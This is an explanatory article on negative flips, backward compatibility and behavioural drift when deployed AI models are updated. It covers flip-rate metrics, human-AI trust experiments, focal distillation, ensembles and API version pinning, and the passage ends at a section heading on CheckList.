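# Negative flips and behavioural drift when deployed AI models are updated

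## What a model update can break, and how it is counted

A model update replaces a deployed AI model with a new version. The new version may be the old one retrained on more data, a fine-tuned copy, a new design, or the same model served by different software. Developers usually release it because it scores higher on average, but it can still get some inputs wrong that the old version got right. Researchers call each such input a negative flip. A related problem for people who use a model over the internet is behavioural drift, in which the model's responses to the same prompts change over time, for better or worse, even though the users' own code stays the same.

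*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the first problem with an invented hospital case. A doctor uses a model that predicts which patients will be readmitted after discharge, and she enrols those patients in a costly support programme. The model is right 95% of the time, and over a year she learns that she can rely on it for elderly patients. Then the developer installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes new errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors and may keep relying on the model for those patients.

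In this example, the update cuts errors from 50 to 20 per 1,000 patients. But if the old model was dependable on the elderly, the 20 errors are mostly new, and they fall in the group the doctor had stopped checking. She had some idea where the old 50 were, so it is quite possible that the 20 will do more harm.

Real flips often look more trivial. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives three examples from the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, two generations of a language model that anyone can download. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the old model chose the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, and the new one chose the howler monkey. A word problem describes a teacher with five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15. The old model gave the correct total, $7,425. The new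 one gave $2,925, the result of counting the five weekday classes once instead of five times. In a programming task about colliding cars, the new model wrote the wrong formula. Sheng and Lu picked these examples by hand after the fact, so they don't show how common flips are.

### The four outcomes

Counting flips takes a paired comparison: run both models on the same inputs, mark every answer right or wrong, and line up the two results for each input. There are four possible outcomes. Both models may be right, or both wrong. The new model may correct an error of the old one, which is a positive flip, or it may make an error that the old one did not make, which is a negative flip. Take a test of 1,000 inputs that comes out like this:

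| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 760 (both right) | 40 (negative flips) |
| **Old model wrong** | 90 (positive flips) | 110 (both wrong) |

The old model is right on 760 + 40 = 800 inputs, an accuracy of 80%. The new model is right on 760 + 90 = 850, an accuracy of 85%. A release note would report a gain of five percentage points.

That gain is the positive flips minus the negative flips, divided by the number of inputs, which here is (90 − 40) / 1,000. An average score cannot show flips because it reflects only the difference between the two counts. An update with 50 positive flips and no negative ones also goes from 80% to 85%, as does one with 200 positive flips and 150 negative ones. From the two accuracies alone, we can tell only that there are between 0 and 150 negative flips. The upper limit is the new model's total number of errors, since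 every negative flip is one of them.

An update can also introduce new errors without changing accuracy. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, trained the same image classifier twice from different random starting points. The two versions had the same accuracy but made errors on different images.

### The measures

Yan and colleagues, who brought the idea to image classification, divide the negative flips by all test inputs. This is the negative flip rate, or NFR:

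NFR = negative flips / all inputs = 40 / 1,000 = 4%

The other natural choice is to divide by only those inputs that the old model got right, since no other input can become a negative flip. This gives the conditional negative flip rate:

Conditional negative flip rate = negative flips / inputs the old model got right = 40 / 800 = 5%

NFR is the share of the whole workload that the update breaks. The conditional rate is the chance that a case the old model handled correctly now fails, which is closer to what the doctor in the hospital would want to know.

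Bansal and colleagues had already counted the same thing from the other side, in a study of how updates affect people who work with a model. Their compatibility score is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right:

Compatibility score = both right / inputs the old model got right = 760 / 800 = 0.95

It always equals one minus the conditional rate. A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors, and a score of 0 means that the new model fails on everything the old one got right. (Bansal and colleagues write that the score is 0 when all the errors are new, but their formula does not bear this out. In the case above with 150 negative flips, every error of the new model is new, and the score is still 650 / 800, or 0.81.)

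The score is based on a stricter definition. Bansal and colleagues call an update globally compatible if the new model is right on every input where the old one was right, which almost no real update will satisfy. They call it locally compatible with a particular user if this holds for the inputs on which that user trusted the old model. The same update can therefore harm one user and not another. If a user never trusted the old model on the 40 inputs that flipped, the update broke nothing she relied on, but the score counts all 40 regardless of who relied on them.

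The last measure deals with a difficulty in comparing tests. A model with many errors has room for many negative flips and a model with few errors does not, so a low NFR may only mean that the new model is accurate. Yan and colleagues correct for this with the relative NFR:

Relative NFR = NFR / ((1 − old error rate) × new error rate)

The denominator is the NFR expected if the two models' errors were independent. The old model is right with probability 0.80 and the new model is wrong with probability 0.15, so independent errors would produce negative flips on 0.80 × 0.15 = 12% of inputs, or 120 of the 1,000. The test found 40, so the relative NFR is 0.04 / 0.12, or about 0.33, compared with 1 for independent errors.

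The same number, a third, is also the new model's error rate on the inputs that the old model got right (5%) divided by its error rate on all inputs (15%).

Yan and colleagues found that their relative NFRs stayed below 1 even when they did nothing to prevent flips. They explain that some inputs are hard for any model, and that models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same ones. A value below 1 is therefore no great achievement in itself, and the measure is more useful for comparing two update methods than for deciding whether one update is safe.

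### One name for two rates

The definition of a negative flip has hardly changed. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) uses the term for image classifiers in the same sense as Yan and colleagues. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies it to a model that learns to decline unanswerable questions, and counts the correct answers the model loses as it learns.

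Papers use "NFR" for two different rates. Yan and colleagues divide by all inputs, while Sheng and Lu use the conditional rate, which divides only by the inputs the old model got right. The two rates are 4% and 5% in the worked example, but the difference can be large when the old model was weak, because the conditional rate equals the first rate divided by the old model's accuracy.

Sheng and Lu's own 164-problem programming test shows how much the two rates can differ. Across their pairs of models, the old version solved between 43 and 125 of the problems they kept for analysis, with 10 to 17 negative flips per pair. For the pair with 43 solved, even 10 flips would give a conditional rate of 23%, but only 6% over all 164 problems. Readers comparing "NFR" between papers need to check the denominator, and they need the old model's accuracy to convert one rate to the other.

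### Which model answers a request

So far, the person doing the counting has had access to both models, but many users of language models never do. The provider keeps the model on its own machines, and the customer's program reaches it through an API (application programming interface), a set of web addresses that accept requests in a fixed format. Each request contains the prompt, a model name chosen by the customer, and a secret key that identifies the customer's account. The provider decides which model that name refers to, runs it, and returns the output.

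Some model names refer to a snapshot, a version, usually dated, that the provider says will stay fixed. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer snapshot. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) describes an early switch of an alias. Until June 27, 2023, a program that asked for "gpt-4" got the snapshot gpt-4-0314. From that day it got gpt-4-0613, while programs that named gpt-4-0314 kept the old model. In July, OpenAI added a note saying that most of its metrics had improved but that performance on some tasks might have become worse. It gave this as the reason for letting customers pin a version, that is, ask for a snapshot by name.

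OpenAI had announced that switch two weeks ahead. In a silent update, the provider changes the model behind an unchanged name without telling the caller. The difference is smaller in practice, because a customer who misses the announcement is no better off than one who never got any.

Providers routinely announce changes to models whose names stay the same. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* states that the alias "chat-latest" points to the Instant model currently used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records four updates to the alias between June 24 and November 24, 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. The changelog also records a change made without releasing a new version. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in the way it encoded images for them. The models' names stayed the same, their answers about images improved,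 and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

Customers cannot reliably tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Google's general names work as aliases. In a 2025 copy of Google Cloud's *Model versions*, "gemini-2.0-flash" points to the snapshot "gemini-2.0-flash-001" and switches automatically when a new stable version appears. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, but "claude-sonnet-4-6", which also has no date, is a fixed snapshot.

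Pinning a snapshot has two limits. First, a provider can keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) constant and still change the systems around them. Anthropic lists the software that routes requests, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which governs how the model picks each next word. It says that changes to these occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour and are the most likely cause when a stable model starts to act unexpectedly.

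Second, snapshots expire. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement. It shut down gpt-4-0314 on March 26, 2026, and suggested GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 as the replacement. By June it had announced that it would also shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on December 11. A customer who pins a version postpones the update, and may then have to move up several generations at once.

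### Rerunning the same questions

A system built on a hosted model can start to do worse because its inputs have changed, even if the model has not. A hospital may begin to admit a different mix of patients, or a shop's customers may start writing in another language, and the model will then make more mistakes. Engineers call this data drift. It needs different remedies from behavioural drift, but live error counts include mistakes from both. To separate them, engineers can send the model the same prompts it got last month, with the same settings, and compare the answers.

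In software engineering, a regression is something that gets worse after an update. Developers check for regressions with a regression suite, a fixed set of test inputs with a pass rule, which they rerun whenever the model changes. OpenAI's *API Overview* tells customers to expect different behaviour between snapshots and recommends that they pin versions and run their own evaluations.

The suite can show flips only if it keeps the result for each input. Last month's pass rate alone can show only a change in the average. With results for each input, a developer can also score slices, which are meaningful subsets such as elderly patients. If all 40 negative flips in the worked example fell within a slice of 100 inputs that had no positive flips, accuracy on that slice would drop by 40 points, while overall accuracy would still rise by five.

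The pass rule also affects what counts as a flip. Sheng and Lu mark a multiple-choice answer by the option chosen, a mathematics answer by its final result, and a program by running it against tests with a limit of five seconds. Under the last rule, if the old model's program passed and the new model's is correct but too slow, that counts as a negative flip, which may or may not matter to a user. Tone and length have no obvious right answer, so someone has to write a rule before a test suite can register changes in them. The same language model can also answer the same question differently on a second run, so a tester needs a noise baseline, which measures how often an unchanged model's answers differ between runs.

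*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* reports that negative flips occur on inputs where the model was confident as well as on borderline cases. A test suite should therefore include easy questions as well as hard ones. It also needs to be large enough, since at an NFR of 4%, a suite of 50 inputs drawn at random has about a 13% chance of containing no negative flips. If all the flips fall in a slice of inputs that the suite leaves out, it will miss them no matter how often the developer reruns it.

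## 2019–2020: more accurate models that make people and software do worse

In the hospital example, what the doctor learned about the old model misleads her after the update. Bansal and colleagues argued in 2019 that people can therefore do worse after an update even when the new model is more accurate.

They consider a person who gets a recommendation from a model, decides whether to follow it, and then sees the outcome. Over many rounds she builds what they call a mental model, which in its simplest form sorts inputs into those where she trusts the AI and those where she doesn't. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) supports the premise that people learn when to trust a system. It reports that when a system's confidence was misleading for one type of input, users lowered their trust for that type. As few as five misleading answers affected how they treated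 the system afterwards.

### Local and global compatibility

Bansal and colleagues' two definitions of a compatible update differ only in whether they take account of the user's trust. Let m(x) be true if the user trusts the model on input x, and let h1 and h2 be the old and new models. Local compatibility requires that, for every input x:

m(x) is true and h1(x) is correct ⇒ h2(x) is correct

The global version leaves out m(x). The doctor's m(x) is true for every elderly patient, so a single new error on any of them makes the update incompatible with her.

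A globally compatible update is locally compatible with every user, no matter which of the model's predictions each one trusts. This makes it a convenient target for a developer who has many users and cannot track what each has learned. In practice, Bansal and colleagues aim only for a higher compatibility score.

### The game

To test the argument, Bansal and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, to play a game. In each round the worker saw a box-like object and had to decide whether it was defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer. The worker could accept it or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

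| | Accept | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| **Marvin right** | +$0.04 | $0 |
| **Marvin wrong** | −$0.16 | $0 |

At first, Marvin was right 80% of the time. A worker who always accepted its answer would earn 0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0 cents per round on average, the same as one who always computed. To make money, workers had to learn Marvin's error boundary, a rule such as "Marvin is wrong about blue squares". They could not learn to spot defects themselves, because the researchers had assigned the true answers at random.

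The game lasted 150 rounds, and at round 75 an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, the error boundary stayed the same and errors became rarer. A second group got a compatible update, which might shrink the boundary from blue squares to small blue squares, so that Marvin made no new errors. The third group got an incompatible update, whose boundary included objects on which Marvin had been reliable.

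Workers with the incompatible update scored lower than workers who had no update, even though their version of Marvin was five points more accurate. Compatible updates raised scores. Scores stabilised again some time after the disruption, so at least part of the loss came from relearning. The workshop paper plots these results without giving group sizes or a significance test, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

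The payment scheme made a loss likely. A player who always knew when Marvin was right would earn 3.2 cents per round before the update and 3.4 cents after it, a gain of 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds. Accepting one wrong answer cost 16 cents, so a single new error could wipe out that gain. Bansal and colleagues set the penalty high to imitate decisions where mistakes have serious consequences. With a smaller penalty, the same update might well have helped.

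The game also differs from a hospital. Players learned the right answer at once. A doctor has to wait a month to find out whether a patient came back, and if she enrolled him in the support programme, she may never know whether he would have come back without it. She would probably relearn more slowly than the players did. But she knows some medicine, and might reject a strange recommendation that a player would have accepted.

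Real error boundaries are also messier than "blue squares". In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, the full version of the study, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found that workers learned a boundary more easily when it involved fewer features and when Marvin's errors followed it without exception. If a real model's errors follow no simple rule, its users know less about them to begin with, so they have less knowledge for an update to invalidate.

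### Whether people notice an update

Three later experiments tested parts of this argument, though none of them compared compatible with incompatible updates as the game did.

In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) changed a model's explanations but not its recommendations. Participants used the model to judge whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default. They noticed the new explanations, but Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that they followed the advice more or less often. In the loan task, where participants had some knowledge of their own, their stated trust changed with how well the new explanations matched that knowledge.

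Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, used a more realistic task, asking 252 people to identify portraits from the American Civil War with the help of face recognition. Each person did eight searches, and for each search the researchers randomly chose a Microsoft model from 2017 or one from 2021, without telling the participant which. The 2021 model returned 20 candidates on average, compared with 378 for the 2017 model, and ranked correct matches much higher.

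After every search except the first, participants said whether the model was the same as last time. They were right 48.87% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and 62% of those where it hadn't. Most searches also involved a new portrait, which may have made model changes harder to notice, and users of real products face the same difficulty.

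People can also misjudge an update they know about. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 participants corrected a software agent that collected coloured balls on a small grid while avoiding lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the researchers either replaced the agent with a new version or, in most groups, let participants choose between the old and new versions. These participants watched both versions side by side before choosing, and had read a warning that updates could make the agent worse.

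When the demonstration used the board they had just corrected, participants chose correctly on only 42.0% of the harmful updates, which is worse than chance. The figure rose to 72.7% when the researchers used the board on which the two versions' scores differed most. The participants were not experts and the test environment was tiny, but the result suggests that a doctor who tries out a new model on a few familiar patients could easily approve a bad update.

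### How often retraining produces new errors

In the game, Bansal and colleagues chose which errors the update would introduce. To see what ordinary retraining does, they trained one classifier on 200 examples and another on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. They used records on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, and tested both logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and a small neural network.

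The table gives each model's AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | Task | Old AUC | New AUC | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Hospital deaths | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
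| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Hospital deaths | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every update improved the ranking but got wrong at least 24% of the cases the old model had got right. The lowest score, 0.40, means the new model misclassified 60% of the patients the old one had classified correctly.

Suppose the old model was right on a share *a* of patients, and the new model stayed right on only 40% of those. Even if the new model fixed every old error, its accuracy would be 0.4*a* + (1 − *a*), which is higher than *a* only if *a* is below 62.5%. So either the old model was poor or the update lowered accuracy. AUC doesn't show which, because it measures only ranking. A model can rank patients better and still make worse yes-or-no decisions if its cutoff between yes and no is in the wrong place. Some of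 the lost compatibility may come from that cutoff. The first model was also very weak, and few real updates bring 25 times as much data.

Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, tested model updates that used no new data. They trained pairs of logistic regression models on the same 6,000 credit records and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Over 25 trials, the average accuracy was 70.5% and the compatibility score was 0.945. Changing the seed alone therefore made the new model wrong on 5.5% of the records the old model had classified correctly.

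They also introduced a second measure, backward error compatibility, which is the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made. A nearly perfect model gets a high compatibility score even if all of its few errors are new, but its backward error compatibility is then zero. For the credit models it was 0.783, so about a fifth of the new model's errors were new. The two scores are not quite consistent, because the first implies negative flips on 3.9% of all cases and the second on 6.4%, although both count the same flips.

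Most of these flips fell on borderline cases. They also tended to fall on cases that a model had learned and then forgotten during training. Over many pairs of models, the number of cases that flipped at least once grew to about 800 of the 1,973 in the test, then levelled off. Two retrainings may break entirely different cases from this pool, so a test suite built from the last update's failures could miss all of the next one's.

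### Noisy data

Developers often enlarge a training set by accepting less reliable data, such as labels collected from the web. Srivastava and colleagues simulated this by training a model on clean data and then retraining it on a larger set with errors concentrated in one part of it.

One experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The update increased the training set from 10,000 images to 50,000 and swapped some of the "car" and "truck" labels. At 30% noise, the new model was more accurate both overall and on cars and trucks, but a noticeably larger share of its errors were new. Above 40% noise, accuracy on cars and trucks began to fall while overall accuracy was still higher than before the update. As the noise rose to 50%, a growing share of the negative flips were in those two classes.

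A developer can therefore use flips to find bad data, though flips can also increase in classes without any. In a test with handwritten digits, the researchers added zeros labelled "6" to the training set, and flips increased on 2, 5 and 9 as well as 6. The effect also depends on the kind of noise. Covering part of the pictures in one class did little harm to compatibility until it affected over 80% of them.

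Tracking the accuracy of each class can miss such problems. Srivastava and colleagues retrained BERT, a language model, to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and gave wrong labels to some of the reviews that contained the word "comedy". At certain noise levels between 40% and 47%, accuracy rose on both positive and negative reviews but fell on comedies. At 47%, comedies made up 59.5% of the negative flips, compared with 20% without noise. The test had only 400 reviews, so these percentages are based on few flips. But a developer who read through the flips would have seen the pattern without knowing in advance to measure accuracy on comedies separately.

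### Training against new errors

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. The usual loss takes no account of the previous model, so it treats an old error and a new one alike. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

new loss = L + λ × D

Here L is the usual loss on an example. D equals L if the old model got that example right, and zero otherwise. The weight λ sets how much errors the old model did not make matter. If the new model gives the correct answer a probability of 50%, L is about 0.69. With λ = 2, the total loss stays at 0.69 for an example the old model got wrong and triples to 2.08 for one it got right.

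They also tried two versions that push the new model to copy the old one's probabilities, as in distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. One version did this on every example, and the other only where the old model was right. Both did worse than the simple penalty on all three datasets. The old model was less accurate and its probabilities were unreliable, so the new model picked up these faults by copying it.

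Training with different values of λ gives a developer a curve of accuracy against compatibility. In these tests the first part of the curve was fairly flat, so some compatibility could be gained with little loss of accuracy. Further along, gaining more compatibility reduced accuracy more sharply. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) suggests that when the loss becomes too large, developers should explain to users how the model has changed. Bansal and colleagues doubt that this will always work, because updates may come too often for users to keep retraining themselves, and the changes may be too many or too complex to summarise.

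The penalty also only partly corrects for mislabelled data. When Srivastava and colleagues applied it to the mislabelled cars and trucks, accuracy and compatibility both improved, but accuracy on those two classes often lagged behind the rest and never reached the level achieved with clean data. The penalty gives more weight to examples the old model got right, but it leaves the wrong labels in the training set.

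Microsoft researchers later put these methods into a free software library, Backward Compatibility ML. Its *Project Overview* lists loss functions with an adjustable weight, and charts that show which errors two models share and which classes the new errors fall in. Only someone who trains the model can use the loss functions, but a customer of a hosted model can still calculate both compatibility scores from saved answers.

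### Errors passed on to other software

The user of a model may be another program. Srivastava and colleagues describe a finance department that checks expense receipts for fraud. A model reads the characters on each receipt, and a second program checks the text against a list of fake company names such as "Nlke" and "G00gle". This check works only if the model can tell a zero from the letter "o".

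Researchers trained a character reader on a small clean set and then updated it with five times as much data, in which 25% of the labels for easily confused characters were wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy fell from 89% to 10% on the digit zero, from 77% to 17% on the lower-case "l", and from 79% to 21% on the capital "Z", whose labels had not been altered.

From these figures they worked out how often the reader would get at least one character of a listed name wrong, which would let the receipt through:

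| Name on the list | Missed before the update | Missed after |
|---|---|---|
| Nlke | 55% | 86.4% |
| G00gle | 85.3% | 99.01% |
| ZUP | 49% | 84.6% |

These figures are calculated rather than measured on a running fraud system, and they assume that errors on different characters are independent and that every font is equally hard to read. The old reader was also too inaccurate for the job, since it would already have missed "G00gle" 85% of the time. The example still shows how the harm arises, because the finance department depends on a handful of characters while the developer of the reader sees an average over 62.

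Srivastava and colleagues chose how much noise to add and where, so their experiments cannot show how often real updates go wrong in this way. They also point out that a drop in compatibility on a test set may do no harm in practice, because the test set may contain inputs that users rarely send. They think a developer may reasonably accept new errors in exchange for higher accuracy when little is at stake.

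## 2020–2023: negative flips in image and text classifiers

Srivastava and colleagues showed in 2020 that a new random seed was enough to cause new errors in a small credit model. Later that year, Yan and colleagues measured the same effect in two copies of ResNet-152, an image classifier, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and both classified 78.3% of its 50,000 validation images correctly. Yet they disagreed on 10.4% of those images. Because the accuracies are equal, Yan and colleagues count half of the disagreements as negative flips. Replacing one copy with the other would cause new errors on 2,600 images (5.2%) and correct about as many.

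A lower error rate is neither necessary nor sufficient for a lower NFR. A new model that makes exactly the same errors as the old one, such as an exact copy, has an NFR of zero but is no more accurate. A new model can also make fewer errors overall and still get some images wrong that the old one got right. Updating from AlexNet to ResNet-152, a much newer and stronger network, removes a large share of the errors, but 3% of the images go from correctly to incorrectly classified.

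Yan and colleagues therefore treat reducing the error rate and reducing negative flips as separate goals. They call any method that tries to do both at once positive-congruent training.

### Reweighting and copying

The simplest method gives extra weight to the training images that the old model got right, which is the same penalty as the dissonance term of Bansal and colleagues. When these images counted double, the NFR on ImageNet fell only from 6.44% to 5.72%. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, it rose from 7.77% to 11.07%. Yan and colleagues explain that a weight large enough to have an effect pushes the network to memorise those images. Memorising them doesn't help the new model with other images that the old model recognised.

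Distillation trains the new model to reproduce the old model's logits, the raw scores a classifier computes for every category before picking the highest. The new model therefore also learns which categories the old model nearly chose, information that the correct label alone does not contain. But ordinary distillation does this on every image, so the new model also learns to repeat the old one's mistakes and loses positive flips along with negative ones.

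In Bansal and colleagues' tests, the simple penalty had worked better than copying the old model, probably because that model was too weak to be worth imitating. Here the old and new networks were equally good.

### Focal distillation

Yan and colleagues' own method, focal distillation, copies the old model everywhere but more strongly where it was right. For each training image, the old model, which no longer changes, produces its logits. The training program checks whether the old model's top category is correct and measures the distance D between the old and new logits. It then adds this term to the usual loss:

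focal term = (α + β × c) × D

Here c is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. The base weight α applies to every image, and β is the extra weight for images the old model got right. Logit matching, the version that worked best on ImageNet, defines D as half the sum of the squared differences between the two models' logits.

Suppose there are three categories. The old model's logits for an image are 5, 2 and 1, and the new model's are 4, 3 and 1. Then D = ½ × (1 + 1 + 0) = 1. With α = 1 and β = 5, the values Yan and colleagues chose, the image adds 6 to the loss if the old model classified it correctly and 1 otherwise.

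They tried several weights on ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family:

| α | β | New model's error rate | NFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (no distillation) | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| 0 | 1 (only where the old model was right) | 31.52% | 5.25% |
| 1 | 0 (ordinary distillation) | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| 1 | 1 | 30.59% | 2.75% |
| 1 | 5 | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| 1 | 10 | 30.44% | 2.39% |
| 1 | 20 | 33.55% | 6.94% |

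Copying the old model only on images it classified correctly worked less well than copying it on all images. Yan and colleagues think the new model must be trained on the old model's outputs for all images before it can reproduce the correct ones. Ordinary distillation achieved more than half of the total reduction in negative flips. It is unclear how much of the rest came from the focus on correct answers, because raising β also makes the copying stronger overall. The table has no run with a larger α and no β, which would have separated the two effects.

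### What the reduction cost

The main ImageNet comparison again used ResNet-18, trained twice from different starting points:

| Method | Old error rate | New error rate | NFR | Relative NFR | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 0.30 | 12 million |
| Reweighting | 30.24% | 29.34% | 5.72% | 0.28 | 12 million |
| Focal distillation, logit matching | 30.24% | 30.47% | 2.35% | 0.11 | 12 million |
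| Ensembles of 16 networks | 26.07% | 25.98% | 1.70% | 0.09 | 187 million |

Focal distillation prevented nearly two thirds of the negative flips, about 2,000 images out of 50,000, and added only 90 errors overall. The model is no larger or slower than one trained without it.

This is an easy case, though, and developers don't usually replace a model with an equally good one. Yan and colleagues also tested more realistic updates. The last column of the table below, calculated here from their error rates and NFRs, gives the number of positive flips lost for each negative flip that focal distillation prevented.

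| Update | Untreated: error / NFR | Focal distillation: error / NFR | Corrections lost per flip prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, retrained | 30.29% / 6.44% | 30.47% / 2.35% | 1.0 |
| Larger network | 25.85% / 4.89% | 26.53% / 2.92% | 1.3 |
| Twice the images per category | 23.65% / 3.98% | 24.77% / 2.85% | 2.1 |
| Twice the categories | 23.65% / 8.05% | 25.11% / 7.37% | 3.2 |
| Larger network and more data | 23.81% / 3.56% | 27.90% / 2.44% | 4.3 |

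In the last row, the untreated update cut the error rate by about 11.5 points. Focal distillation reduced that cut to about 8 points and avoided only 1.1 points of negative flips. That trade is worthwhile only if a new error does more than four times as much harm as an old error left uncorrected. The pattern makes sense, since a new model with much to learn loses more by staying close to an old one. Most of these results come from single training runs, so the ratios are rough.

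A later test on real product data gave better results. *Regression-Free Model Updates for Spoken Language Understanding* (2023) applied focal distillation to a deployed dialogue system, in tests that included repeated updates and mislabelled data. The paper reported substantially fewer regressions, with only minor losses of accuracy.

Yan and colleagues also asked whether a developer could tell in advance which images would flip. Images that flipped tended to have uncertain predictions from a group of networks, but many images with uncertain predictions did not flip, and some with fairly certain predictions did. Focal distillation reduced flips about equally at every level of uncertainty. Sheng and Lu studied the same question for language models in 2026.

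### Ensembles

An ensemble runs several networks on the same input and averages their logits. Ensembles of 16 networks had the lowest negative flip rate (NFR) in the ImageNet test, even though the old and new ensembles were trained independently. As Yan and colleagues added networks, the error rate soon stopped improving, but the NFR kept falling.

Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *ELODI*, explained why. If a developer trains many copies of one network from different seeds, their logits for a given photograph scatter around an average. A flip happens when the update moves the logits far enough to put a different category on top. If the old and new models are both ensembles of m copies, the change in the logits approximately follows a normal distribution:

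change in logits ~ Normal(μ₁ − μ₂, (Σ₁ + Σ₂) / m)

μ₁ and μ₂ are the average logits for the old and new network designs, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ measure how widely the logits of single copies scatter around those averages. If both ensembles use the same design, the averages cancel and only the scatter remains. With 16 copies in each ensemble, the variance of the change in logits is a sixteenth of that for single networks, so the typical change is a quarter as large. If the designs differ, the averages differ too, and the NFR levels off above zero however many copies the developer adds. Zhao and colleagues trained 256 copies of ResNet-18 to check the prediction, and the measured changes fitted it well.

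This also explains how an update can cause a model to misclassify an easy image. Some flips start close to the boundary between two categories, where a small change in the logits is enough. Others start far from the boundary and happen because the new network's logits are very different from the old network's. Ensembles mostly prevent the second kind, because averaging makes such large changes rare.

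An ensemble of 16 networks takes 16 times as much compute to run as a single network. Yan and colleagues call this impractical for large systems and offer the ensemble as a target for methods that use less compute. Their result also required the old model to be an ensemble, so a developer who has already released a single network could not reproduce it.

ELODI, a method from Zhao and colleagues, does most of its extra computation during training. The developer trains an ensemble of networks of the new design, then trains a single network to match the ensemble's logits for the highest-scoring categories, and releases only that network. Because the released network learns from the ensemble rather than the old model, it isn't trained to copy the old model's mistakes. For an update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, Zhao and colleagues report an NFR 29% lower than that of earlier methods. In their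 main setup, the old network had been trained the same way, but they say the method also works with old models that had not.

### Text classifiers

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, looked for the same problem in text classifiers. They fine-tuned BERT-base on tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English-language tests. BERT-base has 110 million parameters and was then a common starting point for text classifiers. They then replaced the fine-tuned model with a copy fine-tuned from another random seed, with the larger BERT-large, or with one of several rival models.

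Every update produced negative flips. On a task that asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, BERT-large was 0.35 percentage points more accurate than BERT-base, with an NFR of 2.82%. The test has about 40,000 pairs, so BERT-large gained about 140 correct answers overall but got more than 1,100 pairs wrong that BERT-base had right. On MRPC, a smaller paraphrase task, changing the random seed left average accuracy unchanged at 86.03%, but the NFR was 4.17%. Across all tasks and updates, the NFR ranged from 1.22% to 15.22%. The highest rates came from a task with about 300 test items, where one flip changes the rate by about a third of a percentage point.

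Changing a model's design or original training tended to cause more negative flips than changing its random seed. The worst case on the larger tasks was ALBERT, which has a different architecture, on a test of whether sentences are grammatical. Its accuracy was 6.33 points lower than BERT-base's, and 10.74% of the sentences were negative flips.

Xie and colleagues then tried distillation from the old model and ensembles of five new models that voted on each answer. The old model remained a single network, which is the situation most developers are in. These are the average NFRs over seven tasks:

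| New model | No treatment | Distillation | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, new seed | 4.31% | 2.99% | 1.90% |
| BERT-large | 4.57% | 2.91% | 3.63% |

Ensembles did better than distillation when the old and new models had the same design, but worse when the designs differed. This fits Zhao and colleagues' analysis, since averaging removes the variation between copies of one design but not the difference between two designs. Distillation also raised average accuracy by more than a point in both cases, unlike focal distillation on images. But on one large task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it increased the NFR after a change of seed from 3.56% to 4.32%.

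Xie and colleagues found an alternative that takes less compute than running an ensemble. They trained 20 models from different seeds, measured how many flips each would cause if it replaced each of the others, and kept the one with the lowest average. On MRPC, this "centric" model had an NFR of 2.79%, compared with 4.30% for an average single model and 3.08% for an ensemble. They measured this on half of a test set of about 400 pairs, so the centric and average models differ by only about three pairs.

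### What CheckList found

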